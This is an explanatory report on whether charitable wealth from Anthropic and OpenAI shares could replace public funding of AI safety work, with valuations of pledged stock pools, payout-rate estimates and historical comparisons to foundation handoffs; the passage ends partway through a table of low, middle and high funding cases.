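# Does private wealth from AI companies make public funding of AI safety unnecessary?

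## The question, and why philanthropy has usually handed over to the state

Philanthropy is private money given for public purposes. In the United States, much of it goes through foundations, which are endowments that rich donors set up with generous tax relief and that can last indefinitely after the donors die. Foundations have often funded the first work on dangers that governments were neglecting, and governments have later taken over that work. The state handoff is the point at which a government takes over.

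AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, has so far followed the first half of that pattern. Donors paid for much of the early work outside AI companies. Those donors are now becoming far richer. Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, two frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models), could yield some of the largest charitable sums since Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller, according to eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). A legislator might reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay for any AI safety work if donors can afford all of it.

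### How the pattern has worked

The political scientist Rob Reich argued in Boston Review that foundations answer to neither voters nor customers. He sees this as a problem for democracy, but also as what makes foundations useful, since they can back experiments that would frighten politicians or shareholders. Even the largest foundations have far less money than rich states, so they cannot fund successful experiments forever. A foundation has therefore done its job when a government or an industry scales up what it tested. Reich's examples include public libraries, federal grants for college students and the 9-1-1 emergency number.

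According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Start of Something Big*, the Rockefeller Foundation set up an international health division in 1913 on the principle that public health is the government's job and foundation aid only temporary, and the division spent more than $94 million in over 80 countries. Governments founded the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948, and the foundation closed its division three years later. The WHO ran disease campaigns that owed much to the Rockefeller model.

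The B612 Foundation, a nonprofit, announced in 2012 that it would launch a $450 million space telescope to find dangerous asteroids, but it raised only a small fraction of the cost, as Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch* reported. NASA ended its cooperation with the project in 2015 and is now testing its own telescope, NEO Surveyor, which it expects to launch no earlier than September 2027 (NASA, 2026).

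Neither handover went smoothly. B612 had not finished anything it could hand over, and the Rockefeller division often found nobody willing to take over its work. In British Guiana, where the division began its first overseas campaign against hookworm in 1914, it paid for surveys, treatment and public education and relied on the colonial government to pay for latrines and a permanent health service. The colonial authorities thought the foundation had unlimited wealth and should pay for everything. In Madras the local government would not fund sanitation either, and the campaign ended in 1928 after six years with mixed results. Economists call it crowding out when money from one source reduces what another source gives. These cases suggest that a government may not contribute when a very rich donor is already paying.

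Lucy Bernholz, who writes about foundations, called the pattern of philanthropy handing programmes over to the state a myth in *Hey Zeus new myth of philanthropy* (2006). Bernholz traced it to a handful of programmes between 1961 and 1966, when foundation staff had close friends in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations. That window is too narrow, since Carnegie's libraries and the hookworm work are decades older. But Bernholz is right that nothing makes a government pick up a successful pilot. *Philanthropy and the hand-off* (Zuckerman, 2019) gives the more recent example of the Harlem Children's Zone, a privately funded programme that follows poor children from before birth into college. The Obama administration tried to copy it across the country but received only a small percentage of the money it requested.

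Andrew Carnegie pledged to build a town's library only if the town would provide the site and help pay to run it, so the handover to public funding was part of the agreement from the start.

### Money, duration and legal authority

Governments have taken over for three reasons, which tend to run together in practice.

One reason states have usually taken over from philanthropy is that they had more money. B612 needed to raise $30 million to $40 million a year, but it took in about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013. Good management could not close that gap, whereas a national space agency could close it with a small part of its budget.

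Governments could also pay for longer, since voluntary giving tends to fade. After a 1984 meeting at Bellagio, hundreds of millions of dollars went into childhood vaccination, and immunisation rates reached 80% in some places, but by 1990, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, donor fatigue had set in. Reich's essay in Boston Review argues that foundations have the longer horizon, because politicians must show results before the next election. These claims can both be true, because a foundation is better placed to wait fifteen years for a risky experiment to produce results, while a tax-funded agency is better placed to cover the same running costs every year. Government funding isn't always steady, however. NASA's asteroid telescope had been stuck in an early planning phase for over five years when Dreier (2020) reviewed it, and the agency's inspector general had found that NASA "consistently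 underfunded" its asteroid observations.

The remaining reason is that the state has legal authority. In 2005, Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres (*NASA ends support of asteroid-hunting Sentinel project*, Physics Today, 2015), and no donor could have given that order. Similarly, a health department can close a well or quarantine a ship, while a foundation can only recommend doing so.

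Legal authority also makes mistakes much worse. The New Atlantis' *Philanthropy’s Original Sin* describes how early American foundations paid for research and advocacy in eugenics, the movement to stop supposedly unfit people from having children. The manager of one donor-funded office drafted a model sterilisation law. Some thirty states adopted versions of it, and states sterilised about 63,000 people. This met the usual test of success in philanthropy, which is that the public adopts a private pilot. The damage came when the idea became law, which is a reason to examine transfers of power more closely than transfers of costs.

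Great private wealth directly removes only the shortage of money. It may also make funding last longer, but that depends on what the owners do. A $100 billion endowment that spent 5% of its assets each year (its payout rate, here the minimum that US law sets for foundations) would provide $5 billion a year indefinitely, provided its investments earned at least that much. The same $100 billion held in one company's shares, and promised by an owner who can withdraw the promise, guarantees nothing for next year. Donors cannot buy legal authority. They can pay for campaigns to change the law, as companies also do. Anthropic, for example, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards. Such spending gives donors a chance to persuade legislators, but any power that results still belongs to the state.

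### Paying, deciding and enforcing

"Handoff" can therefore mean several kinds of transfer. A government may take over the funding, which then appears in a public budget. It may take over decisions about which risks matter most, what counts as safe enough and who gets grants. Or it may take over enforcement, which requires the legal authority to make a company admit inspectors, to stop an activity and to punish breaches.

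Funding, doing the work and holding formal authority are often split between private bodies and the state. The US National Science Foundation ran a $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with a private funder, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. At the WHO, governments held the formal power to decide from the start, yet *Backstage* (2014), a history of its dealings with the Rockefeller Foundation, found that the foundation "profoundly shaped" the organisation and kept up close relations with it for decades. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that private testers might examine AI models under government authorisation, while the government alone keeps the power to block a release.

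The most extreme handover to the state would be of the AI companies themselves. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the United States should turn the two developers into public agencies if investors abandon them. Few people in the debate over AI safety funding want to go that far.

### What AI safety work is, and who has paid for it

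AI safety includes several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to train models to reliably do what people intend. Other researchers study the internal workings of models to find out why they behave as they do. Evaluators test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its testers. Policy specialists draft rules and work out how to check that companies follow them.

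Frontier developers do a large amount of AI safety work in-house, on their own models and with their own staff. Nonprofits do much of the outside work, among them METR, which tests powerful models before their release. University groups also do some, as do AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, usually without any power to stop a release. The dispute over public funding is mostly about this outside work, since developers will presumably go on paying for their own.

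One funder has dominated AI safety philanthropy. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking grants, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, moved about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $35 million. On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of the grant money in the digest. The true share may be higher, because the estimate leaves out Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants and some of its money reaches the field through smaller funders.

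Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell and Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that do the most good per dollar. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune. The two organisations formed a partnership, and GiveWell says Coefficient Giving began as a project inside GiveWell before becoming independent as Open Philanthropy. It took its present name in November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of its money, though it is looking for other donors. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports.

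Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit from it personally. So the main funder of outside AI safety work had a financial tie to a frontier developer well before Anthropic's founders and staff had much to donate.

### Three claims about the new wealth

People who say that private wealth changes the case for public funding may have any of three claims in mind.

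The boldest view is that no handoff is needed because donors can pay, decide and manage without the state. It is hard to find anyone who defends this in full. The closest is a 2026 forum discussion, *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, which deals only with paying. One contributor estimates that AI safety nonprofits will receive about $1.6 billion in 2026, and that funding them until the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would cost about $7 billion in today's money. The contributor compares this with the more than $100 billion that may eventually be available.

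The $7 billion figure rests on the striking assumption that the donors' investments double every year. Spending starts at about $1.5 billion a year and grows by 60% annually, so the amount the donors would need to set aside today for each year's spending is only 80% of the amount for the year before. The total therefore stays modest even if the spending never stops. The contributor admits that the result is unstable. With investment returns of 10% a year, the same spending would cost about $22 billion over five years and about $165 billion over ten. The donors could still comfortably afford five years, but not ten if spending really kept growing that fast.

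A full defence of the view that philanthropy need not hand over to the state would need more than arithmetic. A defender might argue that donors can move in days while Congress can take years to pass a law, and Amodei himself worries that AI will advance too fast for legislators to keep up. The defender might add that many donors with different views will back a wider range of ideas than one agency would, which is Reich's argument for foundations in general, and that developers have their own reasons to accept outside tests because customers and investors fear disasters. The defender would surely also cite the dangers of public power, borrowing from the investor David Sacks, who has charged that Anthropic's calls for regulation are self-serving. The argument, as Newcomer sets it out, is that rules would protect today's big developers from new competitors. Sacks has not claimed that philanthropy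 can replace regulation.

This case is better than its lack of supporters suggests. Its main weakness is that every part of it works only with developers who agree to take part, and the developer that most needs checking may refuse.

A more moderate claim is that AI safety needs government authority even if it does not need public money. Amodei argues for that authority. His proposal would require testing for models above a set threshold of computing power, in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The testers could be public officials or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. Using private testers could keep most of the cost off the public budget, though this is an inference from the proposal's design. Amodei's case for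 regulation does not rest on what donors can afford.

The third claim is that private wealth makes the handoff to the state more urgent. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay from early 2026, argues that as the employees of an AI company grow rich and donate, they become the main funders of the groups that are supposed to watch the company. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, and many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to it.) Even without any pressure, donors prefer work that fits their view of the world, so groups that call for a halt to AI development receive less, and groups whose tests the company finds useful receive more. The essay lists government funding as one of the things that could break this pattern. By the essay's test, the worry is justified if, within five years, Anthropic shares come to supply more than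 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits and groups that recommend binding limits grow more slowly than the rest.

Amodei's view differs from the no-handoff view on enforcement, and from the essay's view on whose money should pay the people who do the checking. British Guiana complicates the essay's case, because a government that sees a very rich donor at work may be slower to spend just when its spending matters more.

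### The steps in judging the question

The order matters, since a mistake early on (treating a pledge as cash, for instance) spoils everything after it.

1. Count the private money, and separate what the law obliges its owners to give from what they have only promised.
2. Estimate how much of it will reach outside AI safety work in a single year. The same donors also care about global health and animal welfare, and they can wait.
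3. Set that yearly figure beside what governments spend on the same work.
4. Check how long each source is likely to last, given that share prices fall, donors change their minds and legislatures cut budgets.
5. Sort the work itself into tasks that money can buy and tasks that need the law. If nothing fell into the second group, the no-handoff claim would be in good shape.
6. Ask whether researchers and testers can stay independent when their income comes from the shares of the companies they study.
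7. Ask who has a rightful claim to decide how much AI risk the public should bear.
8. Choose an arrangement for paying, another for deciding and another for enforcing. They need not be the same.

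## Counting the private money: what is pledged and what binds it

Nearly all of the new charitable money is in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of it is pledged equity, meaning shares that the owner has promised to give to charity, whether or not the promise is legally binding. A dollar figure therefore means little without the date of the share price and the terms of the promise.

Anthropic's side is easier to value because its shares now trade on a stock exchange. The company priced 980 million of them at $83 each on November 18, 2026. On their first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, and by November 23 they had slipped to $87.64 (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They fell below the offer price soon afterwards, but by December 4 they stood about 45% above it, at roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly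 stagnating...* (2026).

### Anthropic's own fund

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), a month before the listing. The plan needed stockholder approval. Eight days after the announcement, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that US law requires before a share sale. Canelakes reports that the filing recorded a contribution of 846.8 million shares to the fund. That was 5% of the company at the end of June on a fully diluted basis, which counts the shares that staff options and similar rights could still create. If the 980 million shares in the offering were all new, the same holding is now about 4.7%.

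The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this over a 501(c)(3), the tax code's name for a charity, so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. But the law restricts an LLC less than a charity. A 501(c)(3) must use its assets for charitable purposes and cannot hand them back to its founders, while an LLC has whatever purposes its owner gives it, and a sole owner can usually change them.

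The shares have moved from Anthropic to a fund that Anthropic owns. The company says none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. A future board may be able to take the shares back, depending on governance terms that Anthropic has promised to disclose in the coming months. For now the fund answers to the company, which the founders will largely run through a special Class F share for as long as they stay, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

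Anthropic's board can also enlarge the fund by adding another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first step at about $124.50 a share. The shares are now at $120, less than 4% short of that. Two percent of the company is about 360 million shares, which would be worth some $45 billion at the trigger price, more than most foundations' entire endowments.

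It would only create the possibility, because the board can decline. The price for the second step is also unclear. "Every 50% increase" could mean another 50% of the baseline, which gives $166 a share, or 50% above the first step, which gives about $187. None of this should be counted as existing money.

Anthropic has set no timetable for spending what the fund already has. In its announcement, it gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund might address, and explains that research relevant to AI safety mostly stays inside the company.

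### Employees' shares and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating their shares. The company matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and pledges from newer employees one to one. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and the company would add roughly $53 billion in matching shares.

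Those estimates imply about 240 million shares from employees and 560 million from the company, an average match of 2.3 to 1. For the average to be that high, around two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to AsiaOne, and if half of them take part, the average pledge is nearly $9 million. Early hires presumably pledged most of the stock.

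Many of these shares are likely to pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. The donor puts in money or shares, gets tax relief immediately and can never take the gift back, but may recommend grants from the account at any later time. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy. The law doesn't require the accounts to pay out anything each year, so a working charity may not receive any money until years after the donor has made the gift.

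This is the most legally secure of Anthropic's three pools, at least once the shares enter such an account. Until then, they are only pledged. The match also makes the total sensitive to what employees do. If somebody on the 3-to-1 rate decides to keep one share, charity loses four. A $1 billion error in TechCrunch's estimate of the pledges would throw off the estimate of the pool by about $3.3 billion.

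### The co-founders' promise

Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares in the company. At the offer price, that 80% was worth $112 billion, which implies about 1.35 billion shares. It is the largest of the Anthropic pools. The founders would still be extremely rich, since their remaining 20% was worth about $28 billion at the same price.

The founders' pledges are not legally binding, so a founder who changed course would break a public promise but not the law. Anthropic's securities filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. This wording deserves more weight than any headline about a giving pledge, because investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing. It doesn't show that the founders are insincere.

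The promise also does not restrict which causes the money goes to. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a children's savings programme. Such a gift could count towards the 80% just as much as a grant to a laboratory that studies how AI models fail.

### When the shares can move

A lock-up is a period after a stock market listing during which insiders may not sell their shares. It is meant to keep a rush of sales from pushing the price down while the market for the shares is new. Anthropic's lock-up also covers donations, so many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

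For most holders, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days from the prospectus date of November 18. That is mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner, once Anthropic has published its first-quarter results. The co-founders must wait up to 365 days, until November 2027, or until the company has published its third-quarter results. Companies usually report a few weeks after a quarter ends, so waiting for those results instead would probably not save the founders much time. They may be able to release some of their shares after about 180 days.

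Very little of the charitable stock can therefore pay for anything before the spring. Anthropic's other commitments are tiny beside these three pools. It has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to Claude Corps (a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits), and $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money has gone to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local causes. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action this year, but that is political spending and doesn't count as charity.

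### What the Anthropic pools are worth

The table values each pool at the offer price, the November 23 closing price and the December 4 price. The share counts for employees and the match come from TechCrunch's estimates, and the founders' count comes from the $112 billion figure. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

| Pool | Shares | At $83 (Nov 18) | At $87.64 (Nov 23) | At about $120 (Dec 4) | Who can still hold the gift back |
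|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70bn | $74bn | $102bn | Anthropic's board |
| Employees' pledges | 240 million | $20bn | $21bn | $29bn | Each employee, until the shares enter a donor-advised fund or reach a charity |
| Anthropic's match | 560 million | $46bn | $49bn | $67bn | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Co-founders' pledges | 1,350 million | $112bn | $118bn | $162bn | Each co-founder |
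| Total | 3.0 billion | $249bn | $263bn | $360bn | |

The total rose by almost $100 billion between November 23 and December 4, although nobody pledged more shares. Each one-dollar move in the share price changes the total by about $3 billion, roughly five times what all the funders in the mid-2026 grant digest together gave to AI safety in 2025.

Even $360 billion is a market price multiplied by a number of shares, and nobody could sell all those shares at that price. The pools hold about three times as many shares as Anthropic offered to the public in November, and selling them quickly would lower the value of the shares that remained. The holders can avoid this by selling slowly or by giving shares to charities willing to keep them, but either way the value of the money depends on how well Anthropic does for longer.

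### The OpenAI Foundation

Unlike all of these, the OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that already owns its stake. It controlled OpenAI before the company reorganised in October 2025 and still does. It holds 26% of the company and can appoint its board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a summary of the OpenAI Foundation's tax filings under its older name, lists total assets of $14.7 million for 2024. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the value of its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion on December 31, 2025. This increase in paper wealth came from the reorganisation, not from a donor. The foundation received a stake with a stated value, whereas its earlier control of the business had hardly shown up in its accounts.

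Of the $167 billion, about $140.2 billion was equity in the business and the other $26.8 billion was the estimated value of rights to OpenAI shares. Only the equity is comparable to a simple 26% stake.

| Date of valuation | Value of OpenAI | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, at the reorganisation | $500bn | $130bn |
| December 31, 2025 | about $539bn (implied) | $140bn |
| June 2026 | about $852bn (implied) | about $222bn |

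The June figure is based on a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI, calculated from PitchBook (2026). PitchBook, a firm that collects data on private companies, scored AI companies for quality and worked out how much the market was paying for each point. OpenAI scored 4.8, at $177.5 billion a point. If new investors have bought shares since the reorganisation, the foundation's percentage may have shrunk, and its stake would be worth somewhat less than the table shows.

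Carrying that figure forward to December would be risky. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections. Until the shares trade on an exchange, valuations of the foundation's wealth will depend on occasional private deals and accountants' estimates.

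As a charity, the foundation must use what it owns for charitable purposes, which is a stronger restriction than anything known to bind Anthropic's fund, but the law does not make it spend on any particular cause. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026), who chairs the foundation's board, restated a commitment of $25 billion, about 15% of the year-end total, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", the foundation's name for preparing society for the problems that AI brings. Taylor gave no date for spending the money and no split between the two causes. The foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year, though it had held the stake for only about two months by then.

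The $25 billion is the board's own plan, which the board could presumably revise. More than 60 organisations joined a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI with a more basic concern, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes as whether assets built up for the public would stay in public service at all.

### Earlier investors who became donors

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which is legally much more binding than a pledge because they no longer own the shares. But their spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, and the ledger lists no amount for the stake. The amount could matter a great deal, since even 0.1% of Anthropic is worth about $2 billion at $120 a share, five times Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025.

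The private total leaves out Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends, because there is no reliable figure for him. It is therefore probably too low.

### How the totals go wrong

Suppose a legislator's aide adds up the best-known figures and reports a total of $423 billion. That sum consists of Anthropic's charitable commitments, which TechCrunch put at $156 billion, the founders' pledge of $112 billion, the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion stake, and the $25 billion the foundation has committed.

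The aide's total shouldn't include the $25 billion, because the foundation will have to pay it out of wealth the aide has already counted. The $1 billion the foundation expected to invest within a year is also partly included in the $25 billion. The founders' pledge can be added to TechCrunch's $156 billion, since TechCrunch left the founders out. A small overlap is still possible, because a co-founder who gave shares through the employee programme could count the same shares towards the 80%.

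Adding Coefficient Giving's yearly grants to the value of the shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away could also lead to double counting. If the unnamed nonprofit that received the shares ever pays for those grants, the total will include the same money as both wealth and spending.

The aide has also mixed up dates. The $156 billion is based on a share price of $95 and the $112 billion on a price of $83, while the $130 billion dates from October 2025. Published accounts make this mistake easy. Olson's October 2026 article based the $130 billion on OpenAI's "current valuation", although PitchBook's figures had implied a much higher value four months earlier. The same article put Anthropic's fund at $100 billion if the company was valued at $2 trillion in its offering. The offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so the fund began at $70 billion and passed $100 billion only in the rally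 that followed.

Such errors can produce overestimates or underestimates. Repricing the two Anthropic figures at $120 raises them from $268 billion to about $360 billion. OpenAI's shares have no market price on the same day, so the foundation should be listed separately, with its own date.

The most serious mistake is to treat a pledge as a gift. Of the $360 billion, the founders can lawfully keep $162 billion, and Anthropic still controls the $102 billion in its fund. The remaining $96 billion becomes irrevocable only as employees give the shares they have pledged. A donor planning for 2027 could reasonably expect much of that $96 billion to reach charitable accounts once the lock-up ends, but a legislator who cancelled a budget line because of the other $264 billion would be relying on decisions that the founders and Anthropic's board have yet to make.

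## Estimating how much will reach AI safety each year

Research groups pay salaries out of yearly income, so a legislator needs to know how much of this wealth will arrive in a given year. For each pool, the yearly flow is:

value × probability of the gift × payout rate × safety share

The value is what the shares are worth. The probability is the chance that the owners make the gift or, for a pool with many owners, the fraction of the pledged value they can be expected to hand over. The payout rate, as before, is the share of the pool spent in a year. The safety share is the part of that spending that goes to outside AI safety work rather than to other causes, such as malaria nets or job retraining. Adding up the pools gives the total.

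Suppose a founder pledges $10 billion, has a 50% chance of keeping the promise, would spend 10% of the money each year, and would put 20% of that spending into outside safety work. None of these assumptions is especially pessimistic, but the expected funding is only $100 million a year, or 1% of the pledge. Safety groups would actually get $200 million a year if the founder kept the promise and nothing otherwise.

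### The published estimates

The best-known estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) added up three pools of wealth as of May: about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees. If the owners want to spend 10% of that $370 billion each year, they will need to find $37 billion worth of things to fund annually. Ransohoff also gives a higher figure, roughly $100 billion a year, which assumes that both companies double in value and that worried donors raise their spending to 15%.

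Some of the inputs have since changed. Ransohoff assumed that the founders owned about 13% of Anthropic. The figures from the stock market listing imply about 9%, but the rise in the company's value has more than offset the difference. At the December 4 share price, the founders' pledges are worth $162 billion, and the employees' pledges and company match are worth $96 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's tax filing gives a year-end figure of $167 billion. The same three pools therefore total $425 billion, and the same 10% gives about $43 billion a year. Anthropic's own fund, which the company announced five months after the essay, raises the estimate to $53 billion.

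In terms of the formula, Ransohoff sets the probability of the gift at 100% and leaves out the safety share, because the essay is about philanthropy as a whole. Ransohoff calls the result "intended" spending and warns that actual spending could be much lower. The $37 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of intended giving to all causes, but the legislator is asking how much will actually reach AI safety.

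Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, gave a similar figure in a September interview with Semafor. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), he expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That figure covers giving to all causes, not just AI safety. Berger presented it as a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and so far only Anthropic has. His estimate is weak confirmation of Ransohoff's, because the two are close enough that they may rest on much the same arithmetic.

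Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), a reply from a philanthropy consultancy, doubts that donors will give anywhere near this much. It quotes Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, saying that the ultra-wealthy typically give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $4.4 billion a year, not $37 billion. It also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently spent at least 10% of their fortunes a year.

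The 1.2% figure is the best evidence against the large estimates. It describes people who still own their fortunes and may never give most of them away, so it already includes the chance that they give nothing. That makes it a good guide to giving by Anthropic's co-founders. It is less useful for predicting gifts from employees who have put shares into a donor-advised fund, because they can't take the shares back, or from the OpenAI Foundation, which has no heirs or personal expenses.

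The Associated Press reports that GiveDirectly has spent months preparing for a boom in donations, but Allardice also hedges, describing the mood there as "cautious optimism".

### What the law requires donors to pay out

A private foundation in the United States must pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, with some adjustments, and must file public tax returns. Neither duty applies to a limited liability company like the one that holds Anthropic's fund, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal. Anthropic could legally leave all $102 billion invested for a decade, and outsiders would know only what the company chose to publish about its giving.

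Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout either, but they tend to pay out faster than foundations. Ransohoff puts their average at 20% to 25% a year, compared with 5% to 9% for foundations. Some accounts pay out nothing, however, and the average comes mostly from donors whose wealth isn't concentrated in one stock that they expect to soar. Anthropic's staff may well hold such a stock. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell their Anthropic shares. Someone who expects a share to double next year has a reason to wait and give more later.

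The same employees have an equally good reason to donate quickly. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, an essay by a donor who made money at a technology startup, assumes that money will stop mattering once AI has transformed the world. The donor therefore wants to spend an equal amount every year until then. Someone sure of having ten years would spend 10% of the starting sum each year, or 20% if sure of having only five. Many people at Anthropic expect very powerful AI soon, so this reasoning could raise their payout rates well above those of earlier technology millionaires.

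Experts on philanthropy disagree about how quickly AI donors will give. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that AI wealth carries a sense of "extreme peril" that should make donors act faster, though few technology executives have managed to give everything away. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, but that Anthropic's founders would probably follow through eventually. His view implies a high probability that the founders will give but a low payout rate for the first several years, which matter most to anyone who expects powerful AI soon.

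After making $41 million of grants in 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has approved $1 billion in commitments over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an account of New York Times reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Approvals at that pace come to $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9% of $167 billion. This is much faster than in 2025 but still below the rate that Allardice gives for ordinary billionaires.

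Under the 5% rule, a private foundation with $167 billion would have to spend about $8.4 billion a year. The rule does not apply to organisations that the tax code classes as public charities, and the OpenAI Foundation currently spends far less than 5% of its assets a year.

### How the giving divides among causes

Anthropic's fund will probably contribute least to outside safety work. Anthropic keeps most of its safety research in-house because that research also has commercial value. The main use it has suggested for the fund is helping workers whom AI displaces. Shareholders had not yet approved the fund in late October (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*), but approval is likely because the founders control the company.

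The OpenAI Foundation has three programmes: one for life sciences and curing diseases, one for AI resilience, and one for civil society and philanthropy. Its largest recent announcements are for work unrelated to severe AI risk:

- more than $125 million for scientific datasets that could help researchers develop treatments, which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced in September
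- $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, among them legal aid offices, a jazz workshop and local newsrooms, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)
- a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI

Together these come to about $225 million, counting the whole of the Rockefeller partnership, or nearly a quarter of the $1 billion in recent approvals. The remaining $775 million has to cover the foundation's Alzheimer's programme and all its other work as well as AI resilience, so the resilience grants total at most that much and almost certainly far less.

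Even with a precise figure for AI resilience spending, only part of it should be counted as AI safety funding. The foundation describes the programme as support for technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. A grant to test whether models deceive their users would count as external AI safety work, but many grants that help society benefit from AI would not. One reason to expect the safety share to grow is that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September.

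Anthropic's employees are the most likely to fund outside safety work. Transformer estimates that dozens of them, and perhaps hundreds, have pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Several advisory groups are ready to direct their money to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, for instance, runs funds for particular causes and invites donors with more than $250,000 a year to join them.

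But AI safety is only one of several causes that effective altruists care about. In July, a popular technology podcast prompted AI workers to donate $40 million for farm animals (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI safety in 2025. The same month, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's global health work to $1 billion. Some employees will also spend on political campaigns, which may affect AI safety but are not charity.

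Coefficient Giving's budget gives a rough ceiling for the share of donations that will go to AI safety. It gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, about 40% of the roughly $1 billion Ransohoff estimates it spends each year, and it has prioritised the subject for a decade. A typical Anthropic employee might give as large a share, but the workforce as a whole probably won't.

The co-founders' giving is harder to predict. Their ties to effective altruism suggest they will fund AI safety, but their first announced gift was to Trump Accounts.

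### A low, a middle and a high case

The table applies the formula to a typical year around 2028, when insiders will be free to sell or donate their shares. All three cases use the December 4 price for Anthropic and the year-end 2025 value for the OpenAI Foundation, so they differ only in what the owners do. A fall in share prices would reduce every line in proportion. Each cell shows the probability of the gift, the payout rate and the safety share, in that order.

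| Pool | Value | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $102bn | 50% × 1% × 0% = $0 | 80% × 3% × 1% = $24m | 100% × 10% × 5% = $510m |
| Employees' pledges and company match | $96bn | 80% × 5% × 10% = $384m | 90% × 10% × 20% = $1,728m | 95% × 20% × 40% = $7,296m |
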